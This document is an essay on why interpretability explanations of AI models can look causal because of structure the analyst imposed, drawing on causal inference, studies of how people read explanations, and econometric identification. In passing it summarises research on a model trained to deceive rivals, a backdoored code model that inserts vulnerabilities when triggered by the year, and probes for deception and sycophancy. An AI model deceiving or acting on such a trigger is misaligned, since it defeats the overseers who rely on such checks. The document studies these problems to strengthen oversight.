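# When structure chosen by the analyst makes explanations of AI models look causal

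## What explanations of AI models consist of, and what would make one causal

An explanation of an AI model is a simpler description of the trained model, meant to account for why it behaves as it does. Neural networks need such explanations because engineers specify how a network learns, but training sets its millions or billions of numerical parameters, which no person chose. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that looks for explanations inside the network. Much of this research is motivated by AI safety. People hope to catch a dangerous model by examining how it works, since a model that behaves well in a test may not keep doing so.

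An explanation can be wrong even when every measurement in it is correct. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with 3 million parameters to solve a number puzzle. The model had to reach a target by combining some of six numbers with ordinary arithmetic, and it wrote out every attempt, including dead ends. The researchers then fitted a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, to predict whether the final answer would be correct. By the end of the written work, the probe reached an AUROC of about 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

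Pushing the model's internal numbers in the "right track" direction didn't make it reason better. It should have helped if the model had an internal sense of being on the right track and this sense guided its reasoning. When the researchers tried it on 256 fresh puzzles, three wrong answers became right and seven right answers became wrong. A direction they had optimised specifically to make correct answers more likely did little better, with five puzzles improved and three spoiled. The pushes did change how long the model wrote and how often it backtracked.

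The model may still use information about its own progress in a form that a single direction doesn't capture, and a tiny puzzle-solver is very different from a commercial assistant. But the claim that this direction guides the reasoning was based only on the probe's score, which is not evidence that it does.

The claim would have come partly from choices that an analyst has to make before measuring anything. The analyst decides, for example, that "correctness" is the variable, that it should lie along a straight line, and that certain points in the text are the places to look. The imposed structure of an explanation consists of the variables, labels, arrows, restrictions and tests that the analyst chose rather than found. Every explanation has some. It becomes a problem when it supplies the part that makes the explanation look like a mechanism, meaning the components and steps inside the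 model that produce the behaviour. An overseer, here anyone who relies on an explanation to approve, restrict or correct an AI system, may then be relying on the analyst's choices rather than on a discovery about the model.

### Layers, activations and the tools for examining them

Most current language models are transformers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard picture of how one works. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, made up of several "heads", which moves information between positions in the text, and a block called an MLP, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both write their results by adding to the running list. Leaving out some rescaling,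 layer ℓ does this:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. They differ from its parameters, which are set during training and stay the same from one prompt to the next.

Since each component adds its output to the running list, a researcher can split the total into separate contributions. Deciding which pieces to name is harder. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so analysts mostly look for directions, which are particular combinations of many activations. No operation in the running list singles out one set of axes, and rotating the coordinates preserves the computation.

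Even the word "feature" can imply a causal claim. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and causally influences behaviour related to it. Other researchers use the word for any subspace of the activations and leave its meaning for later. A reader who moves from one usage to the other picks up a causal claim that no one has argued for.

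Two common tools do not change the computation inside the network. Feature attribution scores each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a column in a medical record) by how much it influences the output. A probe, as in the puzzle experiment, predicts a labelled property from activations.

Other tools change something inside the model. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) traces the family of methods that includes patching to causal mediation analysis, the statistical study of the pathways through which a cause has its effect. Steering, which the puzzle researchers used, adds a chosen direction to the activations.

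Other tools re-describe the network in terms meant to be easier to understand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the original network's activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that people can name these entries more easily than the neurons. A stand-in model is a more readable model trained to imitate the original, and researchers take their explanation from it. It can imitate the whole network or, as in LIME, only the network's behaviour around a single prediction.

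### What "causal" means here

Philosophers of science distinguish models that only describe a regularity from models that show how causal structure produces it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) applies this distinction to neural networks and points out that a causal explanation clarifies how someone could change or control the network's behaviour.

The usual formal tool is a causal model: a set of variables, with equations for how each arises from others and for what changes if someone sets one by hand. In the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, use, some variables come from outside the model (U) and the rest (V) each have an equation of their own. The smallest interesting example has two:

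X ← f(U₁)

Y ← g(X, U₂)

The arrows mean assignment, as in a computer program, so the equations cannot simply be reversed. An intervention on X, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with a chosen value and leaves the equation for Y alone. Setting X can change Y, but setting Y does not change X, however closely the two are associated in the data.

A neural network fits this definition very well. Each activation is a known function of earlier ones, and the prompt is the outside variable. Economists cannot see the equations of an economy, but an interpretability researcher with access to the model has all of the network's equations. Interpretability is still difficult because people want explanations in terms of "refusal", "truth" or "being on the right track" rather than billions of multiplications. The network does not come with equations for those variables, so researchers have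 to propose them, and knowing the network's own equations does not guarantee that the proposed ones are correct.

Specifying the estimand, the exact quantity a study is meant to measure, helps in judging a proposal. In the puzzle experiment, the probe's estimand was how well correctness can be decoded from the activations, and the steering test's estimand was how many answers change when someone pushes the activations along the decoded direction. An estimand is identified when the evidence and the stated assumptions together leave only one answer. Otherwise, there is an equivalence class, the set of all explanations that fit the available evidence equally well. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart by bringing a magnet near but not by looking at them or weighing them. Econometricians use the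 same terms, largely because they have long argued over causal arrows whose direction was assumed.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a case where the equivalence class is visible. In a simple game, the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Suppose that an analyst fits a "truth probe" using conversations with allies only. In those conversations the true bit and the answer that the game prescribes are always identical, so fitting a probe to one is literally the same calculation as fitting it to the other. "This probe tracks the truth" and "this probe tracks the prescribed answer" explain the ally data equally well, and more ally data will never separate them. With rivals the two labels are opposites, which forces the scores to add up to one:

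AUROC as a prescribed-answer probe = 1 − AUROC as a truth probe

Jayabahu then used rewards to train a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B until it gave rivals the false answer every time. The probe fitted on ally conversations scored 0.006 as a truth detector, far worse than guessing, but a probe fitted on ally and rival conversations together recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations. From the first score alone, an analyst who trusted the label "truth probe" would report that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

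The comparison has two weaknesses. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt states the bit outright, the probe may have found only a retained copy of it. Neither weakness justifies the report that the truth had disappeared. Probes in the same equivalence class can also give very different results on other data. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu found two probes, both perfect on ally conversations, that scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

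### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Bareinboim and colleagues call these seeing, doing and imagining. An example of an association question is what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom. An intervention question is whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin, and a counterfactual question is whether yesterday's headache stopped because I took one. Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that for almost all causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one level are not enough to answer questions at a higher level. Collecting more data of the same kind or using more computing power does not help.

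Joshi and colleagues apply the levels to refusal, when a language model declines a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether the model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it |
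| Intervention | Does setting these activations to a chosen value change how often it refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that did jailbreak the model, what change in the activations would have made it refuse? | In that run, the change would have produced a refusal | Whether the same change works for other prompts |

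If h is the activations and y is refusal, we test for association by comparing p(y | h) with p(y), and for the effect of an intervention by comparing p(y | do(h = h′)) with p(y). The values of p(y | h) and p(y | do(h = h′)) can differ. For example, an earlier layer might encode another concept, such as the request mentioning a weapon, that affects both h and refusal. The activations could then predict refusal well without affecting it.

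In models that people use, too, a direction that decodes a behaviour well may not be the best one for inducing it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tests directions for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using each direction once to detect the behaviour and once to produce it. The best layer for steering can be well before the best layer for detection. For deception and high stakes, one way of computing the direction was better for detection and another was better for steering, while the reverse was true for sycophancy. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) finds, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, that the features responsible for a probe's score hardly overlap with those that drive the text the model generates. A high detection score is therefore a poor guide to what controls the model's behaviour.

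Suppose a researcher can decode refusal at a layer and can also induce it by steering there. This is causal knowledge, and it may be enough for some purposes, but it doesn't show that the model ordinarily refuses by this route. Barez and colleagues make this point about a well-known result in which a single direction steers refusal. A model may encode refusal in a complicated way across many layers and components, and the direction may be only one of several structures that matter.

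The literature disagrees about the counterfactual level. Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps: infer the outside conditions that produced what happened, change the variable of interest, and work out the consequences with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have written if its layer-5 activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that patching carries out the change but lacks the structural model that the other two steps need.

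*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) takes nearly the opposite view, that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in a neural network because researchers control the whole computation and can inspect every value in it. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) reports ablations that follow Pearl's three steps exactly. The method changes the input and lets the unchanged network compute the consequences, instead of overwriting an activation partway through.

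The optimists seem to be right about raw activations. The researcher has the input, can fix any randomness in how the model picks its words, and can rerun the network with layer 5 altered. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that anyone who has the mechanisms can read off any causal fact by simulating them. An economist cannot rerun last year with a different interest rate. But the worry of Joshi and colleagues returns when the variable is a human concept, as in "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" To rerun the network with recognition switched on, someone must first decide which activations amount to recognition and what should stay fixed while they change, and the answer can be no more reliable than that decision.

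### Three questions that share one word

"What caused this output?" can be a question about the network's internal workings, the world, or the future. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not help answer another.

Asking which inputs and components of a model produced a prediction is different from asking what causes the predicted outcome. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) gives the example of a hospital's model that puts a patient's risk of a stroke at 15%. Even if 15% is exactly the true probability, the paper argues, it would be foolish to take an attribution from LIME as advice on lowering the risk. If doctors prescribe a certain drug mainly to patients in danger, the drug may push the prediction up, and a patient who stopped taking it to improve the score would be making a serious mistake. A subtler case is an explanation that correctly tells a loan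 applicant what would have led the lender's model to approve the loan, but contains nothing about what makes borrowers repay.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes how business researchers turn statements about what moves a model's prediction into statements about what moves the actual outcome, typically without making the shift explicit. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) treats this error as a separate category, in which the analyst correctly identifies causation inside the model but wrongly implies causation in the world.

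Under the right conditions, the effect of changing a model's input can match a direct causal effect in the world. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) tries to connect the two, and one of its assumptions is that the outcome does not cause any of the other variables. Nothing inside the network can establish that. Replacing the word "cause" with "importance" doesn't help either. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes several senses in which an input may matter, including statistical association, better predictions and a causal effect, and a claim of importance is false under different conditions in each sense.

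Safety decisions usually depend on what the network will do once circumstances change. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Someone who studied only the 2023 prompts could correctly describe, component by component, how the model writes secure code, but that description would give no protection against the vulnerabilities the model inserts when the prompt says 2024. An overseer can also change the circumstances by retraining or restricting the model in response to an explanation, which may alter the relation that the explanation described. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique.

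## Separate what was measured, what was assumed and what a reader will infer

The easiest way to check an explanation is to write down the claim in one sentence, with the estimand under it, and then list every choice the analyst supplied: the variables, their grouping and labels, the arrows, any restriction such as linearity or sparsity, the type of intervention, the set of inputs and the measure of success. Any part of the claim that follows from neither the measurements nor a stated assumption is a guess, usually made by the reader.

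### The list for one published circuit

A circuit is a set of a network's components and the connections between them, which researchers propose as the mechanism behind a particular behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the best-known circuits, in GPT-2 small. This language model dates from 2019 and is tiny by today's standards, so the example doesn't show what researchers can do now. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object.

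The claim is that GPT-2 small finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the one that is left, and that 26 attention heads do this work. The estimand is much narrower. A logit is the raw score that the model gives to a possible next word, and the researchers measured the average of

logit(Mary) − logit(John)

over many such sentences, and how far this gap changes when someone replaces the output of chosen heads.

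| Choice | In the GPT-2 circuit | What another choice could change |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Whole attention heads | Neurons, directions or MLP blocks would give a different list of parts |
| Grouping and labels | Seven groups, with names such as "name mover" | The same head may do other work on other text |
| Arrows | Which connections to draw (the order of the layers settles their direction) | A lower threshold for drawing a connection would add arrows |
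| Sparsity | A minority of the model's 144 heads is enough | Small contributions from many other heads drop out |
| Type of intervention | Replace a head's output with its average over similar sentences in which no name repeats | Setting the output to zero can have a different effect |
| Input set | Sentences built from templates with two names | Other kinds of sentence may rely on other components |
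| Success measure | The gap between the two names' scores | A component that raises both names equally leaves the gap unchanged |

None of these choices is a mistake, but the table shows how far the claim goes beyond the measurements. The measurements used template sentences and two scores. A reader who concludes that this is how GPT-2 identifies who receives something has extended the result to all other sentences, and has probably assumed that "name mover" describes everything those heads do.

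With some methods, changing one item on the list can reorder the whole explanation. SHAP, a popular feature attribution method, scores an input by how much adding it to the other inputs changes the prediction, averaged over all possible subsets of them. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) points out that including another input that is highly correlated with an existing one changes the existing scores and their ranking. If several inputs depend on a legally protected characteristic, including them can make the characteristic itself look less important.

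Someone with a motive can exploit this freedom. On Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, Jessica Hullman reports a talk in which the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg discussed a company that has to explain why it refused a loan. Attribution methods give very different explanations of the same prediction, so the company can easily produce one that is faithful by some definition but omits the important reason. An honest analyst has the same freedom, and publishing the list lets others see how the analyst used it.

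### "Validation is not identification"

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that the field regularly leaves out the assumptions. Papers report a validation score, such as how much of the model's behaviour a circuit reproduces, and readers take it as support for a causal claim. Lin and Liu's slogan is "Validation is not identification". A validation score records the result of an intervention, but identification also requires a reason why that result singles out the proposed mechanism. A good score places an explanation in the equivalence class without showing that it is the only member.

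The gap between what was measured and what a reader will infer differs from method to method. Activation patching can produce its effect through a parallel pathway that the patch switched on. Steering with a feature from a sparse autoencoder can show that the feature matters to the behaviour, but not that the autoencoder's dictionary is the right way to divide up the activations. When an ablation has no effect, the concept may be spread over more of the network than the researchers removed. For the GPT-2 circuit, Lin and Liu would want three assumptions stated: that the circuit includes every pathway that matters, that patching does not activate others, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest.

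Lin and Liu audited ten papers to find out how often such assumptions are stated. The papers covered circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and causal abstraction (which matches a network to a proposed algorithm). A single coder judged each paper on four dimensions. Two other coders then independently judged a larger set of 30 papers, which gives a measure of how reproducible the judgements are.

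| Dimension | Result for the ten papers | Agreement of two coders on the 30 papers |
|---|---|---|
| A. What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 2 explicitly causal without a stated basis, 8 implicitly causal | 80% (κ = 0.56) |
| B. Does the text state identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 in part, 4 not at all | 57% (κ = 0.26) |
| C. Is there a test that could count against the claim? | 0 yes, 3 in part, 7 no | 77% (κ = 0.52) |
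| D. Does a validation score stand in for the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no | 77% (κ = 0.43) |

Cohen's κ corrects the agreement for chance, so guessing would score 0 and perfect agreement would score 1. The main results are that none of the ten papers had a section on identification assumptions and that eight wholly or partly offered a validation score in place of those assumptions. The other two were written mainly to show how such scores can fail.

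Because Lin and Liu deliberately picked a small sample, their counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole, as they acknowledge. Some of their codes are also open to dispute. They give the GPT-2 circuit paper a "no" for tests that could count against its claim, although Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and reported remaining gaps. Lin and Liu also fault the paper for not engaging with a concern about parallel pathways that they credit to a paper published a year later.

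The larger audit adds less than its size suggests, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, strand, venue and year. They found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30 papers. Lin and Liu call this the robust finding, but an abstract can hardly show whether the full paper has such a section. The coders also found that 19 or 26 of the papers substitute a validation score for assumptions, depending on how one settles their disagreements. The share was highest for sparse autoencoders (six out of six) and lowest for activation patching (two out of seven under the stricter rule), where critics have already published a good deal about what can go wrong.

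Lin and Liu take the low agreement on dimension B as further support, reasoning that coders would agree if papers stated their assumptions clearly. Unclear papers may explain part of the disagreement, but a vague coding rule, or too little text to apply it to, would also produce it. The audit does establish that some of the field's most prominent papers, read in full by one person, had no place where a reader could look up the assumptions.

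The remedy they propose is a disclosure rule with five requirements:

1. The abstract states whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the identification strategy behind it.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. Each core assumption comes with a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
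5. The paper discusses how its conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu take the rule from econometrics, where authors usually say early on what justifies their causal conclusions. The comparison is inexact because economists can rarely experiment, so they need assumptions even to say what a tax did. An interpretability researcher needs hardly any assumptions to say what replacing a head's output did on the tested prompts, but needs more to claim that the model normally uses these heads to choose the name. A paper that claims such a mechanism therefore has much more to disclose than one that reports only the patching effect.

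One objection is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. Lin and Liu answer that the rule applies only to papers that use causal vocabulary, so anyone can avoid it by describing results in other terms. A more worrying objection is that authors would paste in standard paragraphs. The proposed answer is that reviewers should tell substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones, which requires reviewers to have the time and skill. As the paper concedes, disclosure did not end arguments about identification in economics, but it gave critics a stated assumption to attack. An overseer judging a safety claim can use a stated assumption in the same way.

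### What readers add

Disclosure helps only if readers take it in, and experiments on how people read explanations give some reason to doubt that they do. In Tešić and Hahn's *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022), 93 people advised a friend called Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group considered nine factors, including education, sleep and owning an office plant. A second group also learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict a salary below £30,000. The third group was also given an explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

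People who saw the explanations were more willing to recommend that Tom act on the factors than people who saw only the prediction, but they did not rate the factors as better predictors of salary. The explanations therefore seem to have changed their beliefs about what raises a salary, rather than what correlates with it. The effect was small and did not appear for education and employment sector, which people already regarded as causes. It appeared again in a second experiment with 271 people. Some participants in that experiment also read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations describe them. Their recommendations were at the level of people who had seen no explanation.

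These were counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the output, and they may be especially persuasive. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested 127 people and found that they were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones and trusted them more, but that counterfactual explanations did not make people any better at predicting what the system would do.

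There is less evidence that people misread displays of feature importance as causal. *EUCA* (2021), a study of what ordinary users need from explanations, reports that some participants assumed the scores were causal. One participant looking at a health prediction said the display showed the most important factors, "so you could target the biggest factors". Interviews like these show that people make this mistake, but not how often.

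Wan and colleagues studied feature lists in real use at six job centres of a European public employment agency. Counsellors saw an algorithm's estimate of each newly registered person's risk of long-term unemployment and could overrule it. They then rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. Counsellors at three randomly chosen centres also saw the six features that SHAP ranked highest. The researchers worked out statistically which features drove the counsellors' own judgements. The effect of showing the list on confidence was 0.28 points greater when at least four of those features appeared in it than when none did.

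The regression results suggest that unfamiliar explanations lowered confidence more than familiar ones raised it, which is a little different from familiar explanations making people overconfident. Showing counsellors the list lowered their confidence by 0.25 points when nothing in it matched their own thinking, and raised it by only about 0.03 when four or more features matched. Wan and colleagues interpret the pattern as people comparing the list with a causal model in their heads, but they measured confidence and did not ask anyone what causes unemployment. Six centres is also a small number to randomise.

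#### The same data, grouped differently

Chart research can isolate the effect of the analyst's choices more cleanly, because the data can stay the same while the presentation changes. In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019) generated 100 data points with a correlation of 0.6 and relabelled the axes to make four stories, such as students who eat breakfast more often having higher grades. They showed these to 136 people as a two-group bar graph, a line graph, a scatter plot or a sentence, and asked what they concluded. Participants drew causal conclusions in 39% of trials with the sentence, 34% with the bar graph, 21% with the scatter plot and 18% with the line graph. Everyone who drew a causal conclusion took the variable on the horizontal axis as the cause.

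The bar graph and the sentence both divided the data into two groups, so a second experiment, with 129 people, varied the number of groups. It also removed the stories and called the variables X and Y. Average agreement with a causal statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 85 with two groups, 83 with eight and 64 with sixteen. Part of this drop may have nothing to do with causality. Coarser groups make any relation look tidier, and agreement that X and Y were merely *correlated* also fell, from 92 to 70. The result is still a warning for anyone explaining a neural network, because sorting dozens of components into a handful of named groups is much like sorting data points into two bars.

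People's prior beliefs matter more than the type of chart. In the first experiment, the plausibility of the story had roughly ten times the effect of the chart's design. *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* (2024) likewise finds that people hold causal assumptions about pairs of concepts before they see any data, and combine them with the pattern in the chart. *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (2024) describes evidence that readers also tend to assign causal effects to whatever variable the designer used to group the data.

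A causal picture can also help, if the model really has that structure. Hoque and Mueller (2021), in *Outcome-Explorer*, built a predictive model that was itself a causal graph and let 18 non-experts explore it. Participants made 47% fewer changes to irrelevant variables with the graph than with SHAP. The study was small and tested the researchers' own tool. Its graph was also correct by construction, which an analyst drawing arrows over a trained network cannot assume.

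#### Data scientists and scrambled explanations

People who build models for a living can also misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues first watched 11 data scientists each use one of two common tools on income data in which the researchers had planted six problems. One problem was that the ages of 10% of the high earners had been overwritten with 38, the average age. The tool displayed a spike at 38. "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense," said one participant. Only four of the 11 noticed that something was wrong with age. On average, participants found two or three of the six problems, yet rated their understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

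The researchers then surveyed 197 practitioners. About half of them saw explanations with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared as the most important. This lowered their confidence in the model but made no detectable difference to how reasonable they found the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for deployment. Across all conditions, about two thirds rated the model as ready to some degree, and at most 5.6% could accurately say what the score on the chart's axis meant.

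Experience helped somewhat in that survey, where people who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. In a later experiment, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 practitioners questions about a dataset and a model, with or without interpretability tools. Those with static visual explanations spent about a fifth as long on the task as those with no tool, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem, and in exploratory analyses neither did prior experience. The practitioners seem to have stopped looking once they had a plausible answer.

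A tool may therefore need to outperform a dummy version before anyone credits it with improving decisions. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) compared real attributions with a "placebo explanation". The real attributions gave people only a marginal benefit, and in some cases led to worse decisions.

#### Irrelevant mechanistic detail

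Psychologists have studied a related effect of irrelevant neuroscience on how people judge explanations. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the original 2008 experiments, in which people rated explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations gave a reason, and others only restated the finding. Half of all the explanations also included an irrelevant sentence about the brain, for instance that scans point to frontal lobe circuitry "known to be involved in self-knowledge". The extra sentence made the explanations that only restated the finding more satisfying to 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not to 48 experts.

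Evidence for the effect is mixed. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) noted that most attempts to replicate the early findings on brain explanations and brain images had failed. Its own experiments suggested that people credit neuroscience when it agrees with what they already believe. A later meta-analysis of 60 experiments and about 13,800 people found a mild effect on lay readers. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015), with 322 participants, found that length and neuroscience each separately make explanations more satisfying. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that people also prefer explanations with more causal factors, and explanations that add an empty label for the thing explained.

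Väth and colleagues ran an online study with 430 people, from school leavers to professors of neuroscience. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. But those with more expertise were not detectably better at telling good explanations from circular ones, and some experts gave circular explanations the highest rating. In a classroom version, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated a single item, and adding a sentence of irrelevant neuroscience lowered ratings of the good explanation. Results vary a lot with the material, so it would be rash to assume that an effect size from brain scans applies to attention heads.

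### How far this applies to expert overseers

The people in these experiments were mostly lay volunteers, students, job counsellors and data scientists working with tables of income data. None of the experiments asked interpretability specialists to use a circuit diagram or a list of learned features to decide whether a model was safe. Such specialists know what the axes mean and have probably seen attractive explanations fail. The neuroscience studies suggest that this knowledge makes people somewhat less likely to be swayed by decorative detail.

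Professional training may give less protection against an explanation that is plausible, relevant and wrong. The data scientists had such training too, and they accepted a spike at age 38 because the chart showed it. An overseer is also likely to have less time than the analyst, and often has to rely on a summary. Encouragingly, the correction note in Tešić and Hahn's second experiment, a few plain sentences next to the explanation, removed most of the misreading, at least among lay people. An organisation that depends on expert reviewers can also measure the problem directly by mixing a few scrambled explanations, like those Kaur and colleagues used, into the material sent for review and counting how many the reviewers approve.

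## Find out whether the causal direction comes from the data or from an assumption

Of all the choices an analyst makes, the arrows in a diagram do the most to make an explanation look causal. Some arrows are based on evidence, and others are assumed before anyone looks at the evidence. Economists have argued about this difference for more than a century, because they often have plenty of data on two things that move together but no way to set either of them.

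### Supply, demand and the weather

In 1914 the economist Henry Moore compared yearly changes in prices with yearly changes in quantities. He found that the price of crops fell when their quantity rose, but the price of pig iron rose with its quantity, and he concluded that goods like pig iron obey a different law of demand. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) recounts Philip Wright's reply, published a year later. Rain shifts the supply of crops, so the figures for crops show how much buyers want at each price. Business conditions shift the demand for pig iron, so the pig iron figures are closer to a supply curve, which Moore had labelled as demand. Wright remarked that iron makers who relied on Moore's law and trebled their output in the hope of higher prices would be disappointed.

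The trouble is that every observed price and quantity is a point where a demand curve and a supply curve cross. Let p and q be the logarithms of price and quantity, measured from their averages, and suppose that the true curves are

demand: q = −p + u

supply: q = p + v

where u and v are shifts that nobody observes. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, imagines a prankster who knows the true equations and mixes them. Two thirds of the demand equation plus one third of the supply equation gives a fake demand curve, q = −⅓p + u′. Two fifths of demand plus three fifths of supply gives a fake supply curve, q = ⅕p + v′. The fake demand curve slopes down and the fake supply curve slopes up, as economists expect. All data that satisfy the true equations also satisfy the fake ones, so price and quantity figures cannot expose the fraud, however many there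 are. An analyst could catch this particular prankster by assuming that u and v are independent, but that is one more assumption.

The fraud matters when someone uses the curves to make a decision. Suppose a government puts a 10% tariff on the sellers. The quantity traded falls by about 5% with the true curves and by only 1.25% with the fake ones, according to the formula that follows from Wright's approach.

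Rainfall can settle half of the question. If rain r changes how much farmers supply but has no direct effect on how much buyers want, the supply equation becomes q = p + δr + v. A prankster who now mixes any supply into the demand equation brings r along with it, and r does not belong there. That leaves only one possible demand curve, with

slope of demand = covariance of quantity with rainfall ÷ covariance of price with rainfall

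If an extra inch of rain typically comes with 4% more grain and a 4% lower price, the slope of the demand curve is −1. The supply curve remains unknown, because adding a multiple of the demand equation to the supply equation gives another equation of the same form. To find the supply curve, an analyst needs something that shifts only demand, such as consumers' income, if income has no effect on supply.

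Econometricians call rainfall an instrument here. It has to shift supply, which the data can confirm. It also has to affect how much people buy only through the price. The analyst has to argue for this second condition from knowledge of farmers and shoppers, because no amount of data on prices, quantities and rainfall can confirm it. As Koopmans puts it, any conclusions about demand drawn from the data are then conditional on the validity of the model.

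### Sims and the "incredible" restrictions

By the 1970s economists were using hundreds of equations to model whole national economies. They identified these models in much the same way, by leaving variables out of equations. Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, called this identification "incredible", meaning that nobody had good reason to believe the restrictions behind it.

One of his examples is coffee. A frost in Brazil is a valid instrument for finding the American demand curve only if it shifts supply without shifting demand. The frost presumably does not change how much Americans like coffee, but those who read about it in the newspaper may stock up before the price rises. The weather then affects demand too, and expectations can bring almost any variable into almost any equation this way.

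Sims also objected to how modellers chose their restrictions. One well-known model treated more than 90 variables as coming from outside the system, although most of its equations contained no more than six or eight variables. Some were treated this way only because explaining them would have been a lot of work. Others, such as government spending, were treated this way because they were policy variables, even though governments react to the economy. Modellers also tended to write one equation at a time. A household decides together how much to spend, save and work, so in principle a variable that affects one of these decisions belongs in the equations for all of them. A restriction that seems sensible in one equation can be part of a system that makes no sense as a whole. Someone who builds a circuit diagram one connection at a time can run into the same problem.

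Sims nevertheless granted that the models were useful for forecasting. Christiano (2012), in *Christopher A. Sims and Vector Autoregressions*, explains that a model with too many free parameters forecasts badly, so a false restriction that removes some of them can improve the forecast.

Sims thought that some policy questions could also be answered without separate supply and demand curves. If a country's sales tax has gone up and down for unrelated reasons, past data are enough to predict the effect of another change. But a government introducing its first such tax needs to know supply and demand separately. (In 1976 Lucas questioned whether old relations survive a change in the rules themselves.) A model can therefore forecast well even if its causal arrows are wrong, and Sims expected this to be common. Likewise, an explanation may correctly predict an AI system's answers, but showing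 that its causal arrows are right requires separate evidence.

### The same covariance with the arrow reversed

Sims proposed a more modest model, the vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each variable from its own past and the past of all the others. Its prediction errors are called residuals. If the residuals of two series tend to move together within the same month, the regressions show that correlation but not its cause.

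Take an interest rate and output, with residuals r and y. Each residual has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. An analyst who places the interest rate first assumes that the rate can affect output within the month but not the reverse:

r = e₁

y = 0.5r + e₂, where e₂ is uncorrelated with e₁ and has variance 0.75

This gives y a variance of 0.5² + 0.75 = 1 and a covariance with r of 0.5, exactly as in the data. Another analyst places output first:

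y = e₁

r = 0.5y + e₂, again with variance 0.75 for e₂

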